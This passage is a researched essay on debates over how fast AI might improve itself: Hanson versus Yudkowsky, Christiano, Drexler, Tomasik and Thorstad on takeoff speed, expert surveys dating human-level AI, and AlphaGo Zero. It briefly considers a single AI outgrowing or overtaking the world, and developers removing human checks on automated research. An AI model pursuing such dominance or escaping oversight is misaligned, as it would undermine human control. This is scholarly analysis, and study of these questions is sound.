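Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog in late 2008 and in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive this century and would make the economy grow far faster. Hanson had predicted that world output would come to double at least once a year. They disagreed about whether a single AI could get far ahead of everyone else within weeks or hours, which Yudkowsky called going "foom".

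Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools for making tools. It keeps its best tools to itself, uses them to make better ones, and plans to stop only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to improve the tools of the people who improved computers. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team did not become radically more productive, even at making tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

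Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was incomplete because better software helped the team work but couldn't enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or change how they learned. Farming, science and computers had the same limitation. An AI could improve its own thinking, so he expected its growth to be much faster than any in human history. This is a good reason to distrust a simple projection of past growth, but it doesn't establish how much an AI would gain from changing its own thinking. Eurisko had gained very little when it changed the code that controlled its operation.

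They also argued about why humans are so much more capable than chimpanzees. Human brains are about four times as large, but Yudkowsky attributed most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. He added that evolution had not taken ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had from earlier ancestors to *Homo erectus*, so the returns had not fallen steeply. If a modest change in design separates chimpanzees, which use sticks, from humans, who build reactors, another modest change might have an equally large effect.

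Hanson attributed human power mostly to culture. He thought that people with somewhat better brains, left alone in a forest, would lose to ordinary people with a civilisation behind them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, the writer Brian Tomasik adds a point from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: the growth in brain size was complete before language, cooking and farming appeared. Yudkowsky could answer that chimpanzees had just as long and accumulated almost no culture, so the brain's design must matter. Both observations may be correct, but they don't settle how quickly a machine could advance if it had the right design and could read everything people had already written.

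Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what AI projects could share. Yudkowsky saw many incompatible designs at AI conferences and expected improvements to stay with whoever made them. He thought that even two AIs with the same design might look at an apple and each form concepts that the other could not use. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many forms and then settle on one, as cars did after the steam-powered versions. Once competitors use similar designs, he argued, information leaks between them and a leader's discoveries also help its rivals. He said this was why farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier great changes.

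Hanson also doubted that architecture mattered as much as Yudkowsky thought. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen a choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference compared with getting many details right.

### What they said about Cyc, and who predicted better

In the debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the value of Cyc's hand-coded knowledge. In 2008 Hanson praised Cyc's "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration". He wrote that other designs might work better, but he expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's contents if knowledge was anywhere near as important as Lenat believed. Yudkowsky thought nearly all of it was bogus. As a test, he proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. A chess computer would play just as well. Cyc might still be able to count, but a statement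 that one meaningless symbol "works as" another would give it no knowledge of engineers. By 2011 Hanson accepted that Cyc might hold too little information, or hold it in the wrong format.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares this and other predictions with what had happened about fifteen years later. The reviewer asks whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's followers would have been more surprised.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Reviewer's verdict |
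|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before software copies of scanned human brains? | Yes | Slightly more likely not | Yudkowsky, on weak evidence |
| Will AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Will one project's improvements help others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| Does progress depend heavily on compute? | No, mainly on algorithms | Yes | Hanson |
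| Will progress come from a few deep insights? | Yes | No, mostly from many small ones | Hanson, on the most natural reading |
| Must AI absorb a lot of human knowledge? | No | Yes | Unclear, perhaps Hanson |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done a little better. Two commenters challenged some of the verdicts. One objected that language models can learn from each other's outputs but cannot really exchange their internal knowledge. The other objected that developers mostly retrain systems and throw the old ones away, but credited Yudkowsky with expecting very general systems and Hanson with expecting huge investment and large projects that sell their output. On the last question in the table, Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without training on human games, and Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for fast progress in narrow tools.

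Neither man described today's leading systems very well. Yudkowsky was right that hand-written facts were a poor foundation, but his own plan also depended on people writing the crucial program. Hanson was right about compute and small improvements, but he favored the wrong source of knowledge, since language models get theirs from text that people wrote for each other.

The heavy use of compute is strong evidence against the scenario in which an AI built in a basement overtakes the rest of the world overnight. It is weaker evidence against one company pulling ahead, since a company that already owns an enormous number of chips can run better software on them at once. The reviewer's predictions concern the years before human-level AI, and none directly tests what happens when AI takes over most of the research.

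### A little help comes before a lot

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, focused on the years before that point. In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, he argued that someone will probably build an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone builds one that is great at it. Developers will use the mediocre one because even a little help is useful. By the time a much better system appears, research will already be moving faster, and the new system will have to outpace competitors who already have good tools.

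Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* gives a simple illustration. Codex, an early programming assistant, might have done 1% of the work of creating a new AI. Its successors might do 2%, 5% and 50%, and an AGI would by definition be able to do all of it. If the AI's share takes no time and people do the rest at their usual pace, the speed of the whole is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share done by AI)

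| Share done by AI | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times normal |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

So research speeds up well before people leave the process. But automating the last few per cent of research matters far more than automating the first fifty, and AI might get through that last part quickly. Christiano's argument makes a jump from no help to full automation unlikely, but it doesn't show that the whole transition will be slow. He accepted this. He expected a "slow" takeoff, defined by economic output, that would still be faster than any growth in history.

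The nuclear pile gives some support to both sides. Fermi withdrew the control rod in steps. After each step, the neutron count rose and then levelled off at a higher value, until one final step made it keep rising. The readings showed that the threshold was approaching. Yudkowsky worried about a builder who doesn't understand neutrons and keeps adding uranium to see what will happen. That builder would get the same readings but might not know what they meant.

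Christiano also responded to the chimpanzee analogy. Evolution did not select chimpanzees' ancestors for inventing technology, so a large improvement in that ability could remain unrealized for millions of years. Once selection favored the ability, progress looked sudden. AI developers look for useful abilities all the time, so they are less likely to miss such a large gain. That weakens the analogy, although developers could still overlook something important because they don't know how to measure it.

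Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI technology could improve itself without any one program rewriting its own code. He divided AI research into tasks such as gathering data, proposing designs, writing code and testing the results, each of which a separate AI service could automate. People and other services would combine these services to produce new ones, which might include better tools for AI research.

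Drexler's account supports Hanson's view that improvement comes from many parts, possibly with many owners, but it doesn't imply that progress will be slow. Drexler thought that automating research was the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and he expected that people could guide it by choosing each service's purpose. It is less certain that they would. Human checks take time, so a developer in a hurry has a reason to connect the services and let them run without them.

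### Tomasik's soft takeoff

Tomasik, who had worked as a software engineer at Microsoft for four years, expected a soft takeoff, in which much of society adapts to a series of partial advances. He thought it would take at least years, and perhaps decades, to get from human-level AI to something far smarter than all of humanity.

He wrote the usual argument for an intelligence explosion as two equations, where *I* is the intelligence of AI and *t* is time. While people improve AI, its intelligence grows at a constant rate, so dI/dt = c. When AI improves itself, the growth rate is proportional to its current intelligence, so dI/dt = kI, and *I* grows exponentially.

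Tomasik noted that the outcome depends on the constants. If two projects start at a level of 1, and people add one unit a year to the first while the second improves itself by 2% a year, the second needs about 286 years to catch up. He also doubted the form of the second equation, because the problems might get harder as the AI gets cleverer. People today are improving systems much less intelligent than themselves, while an AI at the frontier would have to improve something as clever as itself, with no better example to copy.

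In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom suggested that an AI might suddenly become able to read and absorb the whole internet. Tomasik replied that an AI with the reading ability of a six-year-old would probably come before one with the ability of a ten-year-old, and that its owners would already have given it the internet to read. Bostrom also thought that funding might rise sharply once an AI reached human level. Tomasik guessed that funding could multiply by 10 or perhaps 50, but expected governments and companies to start spending before AI reached that level.

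He responded to the claim that the distance from a "village idiot" to Einstein is tiny in the space of possible minds by arguing that Einstein with a million village idiots working for him would get more done than Einstein alone. Limited AI tools add to human ability in the same way, so research may pass through many intermediate levels before an AI can do it unaided. An AI that wanted to outgrow the world would also have to compete with several billion people and all their equipment. It might do better by selling its services, as most ambitious people do.

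He thought speed and copying were the strongest arguments for the opposing view. A human-level AI that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person might do the work of 10,000 engineers, and its owner could run more copies. He expected other AI systems to be almost as fast by then, which would make it harder for one project to take over. But that doesn't make the change slow for people, who would still work at their old speed.

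### Does writing software teach people to expect a slow takeoff?

Tomasik's *Predictions of AGI Takeoff Speed vs. Years Worked in Commercial Software* (Reducing Suffering, 2014) plotted the views of 23 named people against rough estimates of their experience. People with more years in the industry tended to expect a softer takeoff. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who had little or no commercial experience, were towards the hard end, while several people with about thirty years of it were towards the soft end.

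An obvious explanation is that commercial programmers have spent years watching simple plans run into unexpected details, but the chart is very weak evidence for it. Tomasik chose mainly people whose opinions he already knew, and included himself. He made the chart in a few hours, and some of the entries are guesses. He gave Bill Gates about 20 years of experience because much of Gates's time at Microsoft had gone into business. He inferred that Elon Musk expected a hard takeoff from Musk's short timeline and evident alarm, which confuses when AI will arrive with how fast it will improve afterward.

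With 23 people, a few exceptions also matter. Richard Loosemore, who had 32 years of experience, expected a fast takeoff. Nikola Danaylov, who had no experience that Tomasik could find, expected a soft one, as did Christiano, then a graduate student.

Even a reliable correlation would not establish its cause. People who expect a sudden explosion may avoid ordinary software jobs and go to work on AI risk. Age and social circle could also explain the pattern, since Tomasik observed that the people at Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes were generally younger than other futurists. It would be better to survey the same people before and after they worked in industry, or to compare people of the same age from the same organisations. Tomasik changed his own mind in early 2014, when a friend argued that computing power would be a severe limit.

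Tomasik compared the chart with a survey of AI experts. Their median answer gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within two years of reaching human level, and a 75% chance within thirty years. So the experts also leaned towards a slower takeoff, but they had other kinds of experience, and the survey did not measure whether years of commercial programming improve a person's judgment. Programmers in 2014 had mostly learned how hard it is to write software by hand, and training a system might involve different difficulties.

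### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants that machines may reach human-level intelligence, but he doubts the growth that is supposed to follow. The future that Good's followers describe would require AI's intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was perhaps hundreds or thousands of times that of a person.

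Bostrom expressed the rate at which an AI's intelligence grows as the effort and skill that go into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. If a cleverer AI adds to the effort and becomes easier to improve, growth is faster than exponential. Under one set of his assumptions, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model of world population, which fitted the past well and implied an infinite population by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and the United Nations has projected that the population will level off at about 11 billion.

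Thorstad thinks a claim this strong needs strong evidence. Chalmers had argued that small differences in ability can have large results, citing Turing, who helped create the computer when an average person would have created nothing comparable. Thorstad objects that one example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, is weak evidence about later returns. It is also unclear whether Turing was only slightly better than average at designing machines. The objection succeeds against Chalmers's example but doesn't establish what the actual returns are.

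Thorstad next argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. But the result depends on the scale used to measure performance. In chess, a 400-point lead in Elo rating corresponds to odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead to about a hundred to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad could fairly reply that anyone who predicts a thousandfold increase in intelligence should say which scale they mean.

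He also points to limits on chip-making. Chips overheat, their smallest parts are approaching the size of atoms, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. These limits make infinite growth impossible, but they would rule out a large acceleration only if they took effect soon, and Chalmers's point that human brains are probably far from the physical limit still stands. Developers can also get more computing power by buying more chips, as they have in the 2020s.

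Thorstad's evidence that good ideas get harder to find is more troubling. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep doubling the capacity of chips every two years grew 18-fold. Thorstad adds that using AI systems as researchers would not remove the problem, because the easy discoveries would still be gone.

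But the chip figures also show how progress could speed up. There were about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so each needed roughly 14% more research than the last. Better chips don't increase the number of human researchers, but a chip with twice the capacity could run about twice as many AI researchers, which is far more than the 14% increase needed. If research labour were the only limit, progress would accelerate even though each new idea was harder to find. The calculation leaves out the factories and experiments, which might not speed up.

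Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks applies here. If nine tenths of a process becomes almost instant and the rest takes as long as before, the whole runs only ten times faster. Yudkowsky expected a clever AI to find ways around obstacles, for example by replacing a slow step, but some steps may have no substitute. Even so, research that ran ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into a year. That would still count as an intelligence explosion, though it would fall far short of Bostrom's curve.

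## Dating human-level AI from past progress and expert surveys, 2009 to 2023

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mainly about what would happen once machines could do the work of AI researchers, and neither man's theory gives a date for that. To estimate one, forecasters could ask researchers how far AI had come and work out how long the rest would take, or ask them to name the year.

### Hanson's sum

In 2012 Robin Hanson presented a paper at a conference on his old subject, the use of probability in AI. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges thought 27% of the sentences were true and 8% described an event that mattered.

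Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that AI had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability in the previous twenty years, at least in the areas he knew best, and that it had not noticeably sped up. A few colleagues with twenty years in the field roughly agreed. The rest is division:

years for the whole distance = 20 ÷ share covered in 20 years

At 10% every 20 years, the whole distance takes 200 years, and at 5% it takes 400. Subtracting the 20 years already gone leaves 180 or 380 years, roughly two to four centuries. Turing and Lenat had each estimated the labour needed to carry out a plan for building the machine, whereas Hanson extrapolated from past progress alone.

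Until 2017, Hanson kept putting the question to experts he met. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, collected their answers in *Hanson AI Expert Survey*. The table shows some of these answers, with the calculation for each.

| Expert and year | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
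| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation (Cyc's field) | 10% | 180 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction, such as timetabling | Already past human level | 0 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | 180 |

### What the sum takes for granted

The answers range from zero to two thousand years, so the forecast depends on how many of these subfields a human-level machine needs. If it needs all of them, the slowest determines the date. AI Impacts assumed that AI would reach human level when the median subfield did, but noted that a few subfields might be enough, or that an important one might not exist yet.

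The sum also assumes that a researcher can measure the distance to human-level ability. Mitchell could compare the programs of 1992 with those of 2012, but nobody had seen a program that drew analogies as well as a person. "Five per cent" might mean that programs could do 5% of what people can, that researchers had found 5% of the necessary ideas, or only that there was a very long way to go.

Hanson's calculation also assumes that progress continues at a constant speed. If an ability doubles every two years, it takes less than nine years to go from 5% of its final level to 100%. But someone who had watched it climb to 5% over two decades would use Hanson's calculation and expect to wait another 380 years. Computing power has grown in roughly this way. If the amount available to AI researchers rose a thousandfold in twenty years, another 372 years at that rate would multiply it by about 10^56,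 which is physically absurd. Either human-level AI needs that much computing power, or the later stages go much faster than the early ones. Someone who thinks the field lacks ideas rather than computing power could still accept the long dates.

Hanson asked people to judge each area as they would have defined it twenty years earlier. This was a sensible precaution against picking out, in hindsight, the areas that went well. But it tied the estimate to how researchers divided the field in the 1990s, and it could not allow for a new method that advanced several areas at once.

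### The same question, put to more people

In 2016, AI Impacts and its collaborators included a version of Hanson's question in a survey of machine learning researchers. Respondents said how many years they had worked in their area and what share of the distance to human ability it had covered in that time. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) extrapolates both sets of answers from 2020.

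| Whose answers | Median years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's respondents, about 15 people | 372 | 2392 |
| All 2016 respondents | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016, at least 20 years in the subfield | 142 | 2162 |
| 2016, less than 10 years in the subfield | 24 | 2044 |
| 2016, answering about machine learning as a whole | 32 | 2052 |

Anyone who answered 5% in 2012 produces the top figure exactly: 400 years, less the twenty already spent, less eight more to reach 2020.

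Hanson had asked only people with at least twenty years' experience, which explains a good part of the gap. AI Impacts suggested that most of the progress may have been recent, in which case a veteran's average would include many slow years that a newcomer never saw. Consistent with this, 67% of respondents in the 2016 survey thought progress in their area was speeding up. Four of the nine people who answered that question for Hanson thought so too, and three of those four, who replied in 2015 or 2016, said the acceleration had begun only in the past few years. If it continued, even 36 years would be too long, but the veterans' slower average might be the better guide if it was a brief burst.

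Another possible cause is the way the estimates are calculated. If someone had spent six years in a subfield and thought it had covered 13% of the distance to human level in that time, their answer would imply a wait of 36 years from 2020. An answer of 12% from someone who had spent twenty years there would imply a wait of about 142 years. If people tend to name a modest fraction however long they have worked in a subfield, veterans will always appear to expect slower progress.

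The direct answers in the same survey partly support this. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) found in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that seniority did not predict the year in which people expected machines to outperform humans. Newcomers' and veterans' fractions implied dates more than a century apart, but the two groups apparently gave similar dates when asked directly. The veterans may also have expected progress to speed up, in which case they would have rejected Hanson's calculation. Only eight people in the sample had twenty years' experience, so the 142 figure is rough.

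The two surveys also covered different kinds of AI. Hanson's respondents included specialists in analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, where hand-written systems had long been important. Everyone in the 2016 sample had published at a machine learning conference. The gap between 372 and 36 years therefore partly reflects the difference between hand-programmed and learned systems.

People who answered about machine learning as a whole gave answers implying that human level was 32 years away, while those who answered about a narrower area, such as robotics, implied 44 years. The whole field presumably would not reach human level before its parts did, so the gap suggests that few respondents had a definite estimate in mind.

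### Which approach would get there

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington, who were asked how and when human-level AI would be achieved. The choices of method included neural networks, probability theory, evolutionary learning, a large hand-coded knowledge base, and an "integrative" design that combined several methods. A strong majority preferred to combine methods. According to a magazine summary of the results, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), probability theory did best among the single techniques, but none of them had strong support from more than a few people.

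Many respondents thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers. When asked to imagine an extra $100 billion a year in funding, they moved their predicted dates by only a few years, and several thought so much money would slow progress by turning scientists into administrators. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that a typo made the figure $1 billion for some respondents, which makes the result harder to interpret.

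The median forecast among attendees at a conference on building general intelligence gave a 50% chance that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2040. Such attendees are likely to be optimistic. At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College with a broader range of AI researchers, 41% of voters thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would.

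Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a larger and more varied group in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to about 550 people, and 170 replied. The people they contacted were participants in two sets of conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in AI. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Before asking for a date, they asked which research approaches might contribute most, allowing multiple answers.

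| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42% |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42% |
| Artificial neural networks | 40% |
| Faster computing hardware | 37% |
| Large-scale datasets | 36% |
| Methods completely unknown today | 33% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29% |
| Logic-based systems | 21% |
| No method will ever contribute | 18% |

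Logic-based systems, the closest option to Lenat's approach, had about half the support of neural networks. But no approach had a majority, and a third of respondents thought a still-unknown approach might be among the most important. The groups mostly agreed, except on whole brain emulation, copying a scanned human brain in software. Of the people at the artificial general intelligence conferences, 46% chose it, but none of the most-cited authors did.

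Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people favoured and the dates they expected. This counts against the assumption that forecasters work out a route and then derive a date from it, though ticking boxes on a deliberately mixed list is a crude way to state a view of the route. Respondents may also not have connected their answers, since about 18% said that no method would ever contribute to high-level machine intelligence, but only 4% said that its chance of existing would never reach 50%.

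In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of existing by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The largest group, from the artificial general intelligence conferences, pulled the first date forward. It supplied 72 of the 170 replies and had a median of 2040, while the other three groups had medians of 2048, 2050 and 2050. Some sceptics refused to take part, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To see how much non-response had affected the results, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three then answered, too few to tell.

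### What would follow

Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon after reaching high-level intelligence machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. Tomasik compared these answers with his chart of programmers. The groups differed widely, which the overall medians do not show. The median estimate of the chance that this would happen within thirty years was 90% among respondents from the artificial general intelligence conferences and 50% among the most-cited authors.

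From 2016 onward, AI Impacts asked researchers about Good's argument more directly in its surveys. One question described a feedback loop in which AI systems do nearly all research and development, and technological progress speeds up more than tenfold in under five years. Of the 299 people whose answers appear in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), about 29% thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it roughly even odds, and 47% thought it unlikely.

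Other respondents considered what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median answers gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, within two years of that point, and an 80% chance within thirty. They gave a 10% chance of machines vastly better than humans at all professions within two years, and a 60% chance within thirty. Rating the acceleration as more likely makes sense if they expected that large numbers of cheap systems, each only somewhat better than a person, would be enough to cause it.

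These medians hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, although the expected date of human-level machines became fourteen years earlier. Researchers saw AI improve faster than they had expected, but this evidently did not persuade them that it would take off faster later.

In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also asked how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade if a given input had been halved. Respondents thought that a slower fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have reduced it the least. If they were right, a large supply of artificial researchers would speed up AI less than Good expected, unless it came with much more computing power. But the answers varied widely, and so many people chose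 0% or 100% that some had probably misread the question.

### The dates, and the wording

The AI Impacts surveys asked for the date of human-level machines in two ways. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The years below are those by which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening.

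| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The gap between the "tasks" and "occupations" forecasts was 77 years in 2016 and 69 years in 2023, so it was not peculiar to one sample. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it, but they suggest several possibilities. Respondents asked about occupations first considered four particular jobs and then named one they expected to be among the last to go, which may have made them think of the difficulties. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some may also have thought that automating an occupation meant actually replacing the workers, although the question said otherwise.

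One of the four jobs was "AI researcher". In 2016 the median estimates for automating it ranged from 80 years, among people who had studied in Europe, to 124 years, among those who had studied in North America. But people who were asked about tasks expected machines to beat humans at all of them within 45 years, which would include AI research. The argument about an intelligence explosion depends more on when machines could take over AI research than on any other date, and the survey's estimates of that date are decades apart.

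A subtler change in how the question was asked also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a 50% chance of human-level machines, and the other half gave the chance that such machines would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. A person with a settled opinion would give consistent answers to both versions. In 2023 the first version produced a wait of 17 years and the second 34. Grace (2022) reported the same pattern in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, with waits of 29 and 46 years. The published date of 2047 gives the two versions equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

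Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, ran a similar survey in 2019 with an easier target, machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The median forecast was 2060, practically the same as for every task, even though an easier target should arrive sooner. They also resurveyed 49 people from the 2016 survey, and the group's date had moved from 2062 to 2076 in little more than three years. With so few people this could be chance, but it gives no sign that researchers anticipated language models.

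Forecasts also varied with where respondents had studied. In 2016, those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. By 2023, the Asian group's forecast was only 11 years earlier than everyone else's. A single date also leaves out how unsure the forecasters were. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts lists a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2186.

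### How the forecasts have fared

The surveys also asked about narrower milestones, and many of the predicted dates have passed. After the release of ChatGPT, the writer Scott Alexander checked 32 of these milestones in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The 2016 forecasts looked excellent. Researchers had been too early on six milestones and too late on six, and had correctly predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

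The 2022 forecasts for the same milestones were badly wrong. Nine events came earlier than the researchers had expected and none came later. Some had happened before the survey. A poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but in 2022 researchers did not expect a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. ChatGPT reached another five milestones about three months after the survey closed, and researchers had expected those to take four to ten years.

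Alexander's explanation is that people often choose a length of time that sounds reasonable rather than a date. Whenever they are asked, they say a task that seems hard but possible is "about six years away." Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median date moved three years later, halfway between the six years expected if people did only this and the zero expected if they kept their original forecasts. On this view, the 2016 group was accurate partly by luck, because AI took about as long as they thought a moderately hard problem should take. Deciding whether each milestone was met requires some judgment, as Levermore (2023) acknowledged in a separate scoring of the 2016 forecasts, but no plausible regrading would make the 2022 forecasts accurate.

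The largest errors were in mathematics. In 2016 researchers expected that AI would take until 2066 to prove theorems worthy of a top journal, and in 2023 they still thought this was 22 years away. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that AI had proved dozens of specialised theorems by the summer of 2026. Much shorter-range forecasts were difficult too. The article's writer predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, decided within months that the prediction had failed, and then found the case less clear-cut.

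Hanson's extrapolation worked poorly for language. Kautz's 2016 estimate of 10% implied human-level ability in about 2196, and Cardie's estimate of 20% implied 2093. Few people who have used a current language model would defend either date. Both experts may have described the previous twenty years accurately, but learned systems were replacing the older methods, and past rates of progress are a poor guide when methods change.

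The answers about routes have proved a little more accurate. Respondents rightly expected little from logic-based systems, and more than a third of Müller and Bostrom's sample backed each of the main ingredients of today's leading models: neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets. Cognitive science, the most popular choice, has contributed much less. The 2009 group's doubts about money look even more mistaken, since developers have improved their models largely by spending enormous sums on computing.

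Some forecasts were too early. Researchers in 2016 expected a machine to beat the best players of the video game *Angry Birds* by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021. Neither had happened when Alexander checked. Such delays limit how much the surprises in mathematics should move the date for "every task", because that date depends on the last task machines master. In 2023 researchers expected it to take 17 years before machines could wire a new house. An AI that proved great theorems but couldn't do the wiring would not meet the survey's definition, so 2047 could still be about right. The same survey gives no date for human-level AI defined as the ability to do nearly all intellectual work, which excludes the wiring.

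## How learned systems overtook hand-programmed ones, 2012 to 2026

### Recognising photographs

In 2012, the year of Hanson's estimate, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in a contest for recognising photographs. The organisers supplied about 1.2 million labelled pictures in 1,000 categories. Each program then named five categories for every new picture, and its answer counted as an error if the right category was not among them. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports an error rate of 15.3% for the network, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

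Most specialists had believed that people must design vision systems by hand, using detailed knowledge of the task. The Toronto researchers recall that a leading conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

The Toronto network learned by backpropagation, a method in use since the 1980s that calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the network's errors. Earlier networks with many layers had given disappointing results, mainly for lack of labelled data and computing power. The Toronto network had 60 million parameters and trained for five or six days on two graphics chips made for video games. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the code that ran it on those chips mattered more than any new algorithm. The post also estimates that compute for machine learning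 doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, an increase of about 65,000 times.

A contest in labelling photographs is weak evidence about human-level intelligence. But the winners expected to get better results simply by waiting for faster chips and larger sets of pictures, whereas Lenat's staff could improve Cyc only by writing more of it.

### AlphaGo, with and without human games

Go has too many positions for a computer to search them all, and programmers had never managed to write down what makes a position good. AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, learned this in two stages. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), researchers first trained it to imitate 100,000 games by strong amateurs. It then played against itself and learned from the results, a method called reinforcement learning. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

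AlphaGo still owed a lot to people, because it had studied their games and used some features of the board that programmers had picked out. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, had neither advantage. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop:

1. A neural network starts with random weights. Given a board, it produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
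2. Before every move, a search program uses those outputs to explore 1,600 continuations. It usually finds a stronger move than the network would have chosen alone.
3. The program plays both sides to the end of the game and records the winner.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities come closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual results.
5. The better network guides the next round of searches, which find better moves again.

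A new network replaced the old one only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. The researchers then trained a larger network for 40 days and compared several programs by Elo rating, the scale used in chess.

| Program | Learned from human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
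| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without the search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero is best compared with AlphaGo Master, which had the same architecture and learning algorithm but started with human games and hand-made features. AlphaGo Zero won their match 89 to 11, so starting that way apparently did some harm. But most of the improvement since 2016 came before AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Master was rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, and AlphaGo Zero added only 327 more. AlphaGo Master had also beaten top professionals 60 to 0, so learning from people first had not limited it to human level.

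### What Yudkowsky and Hanson concluded

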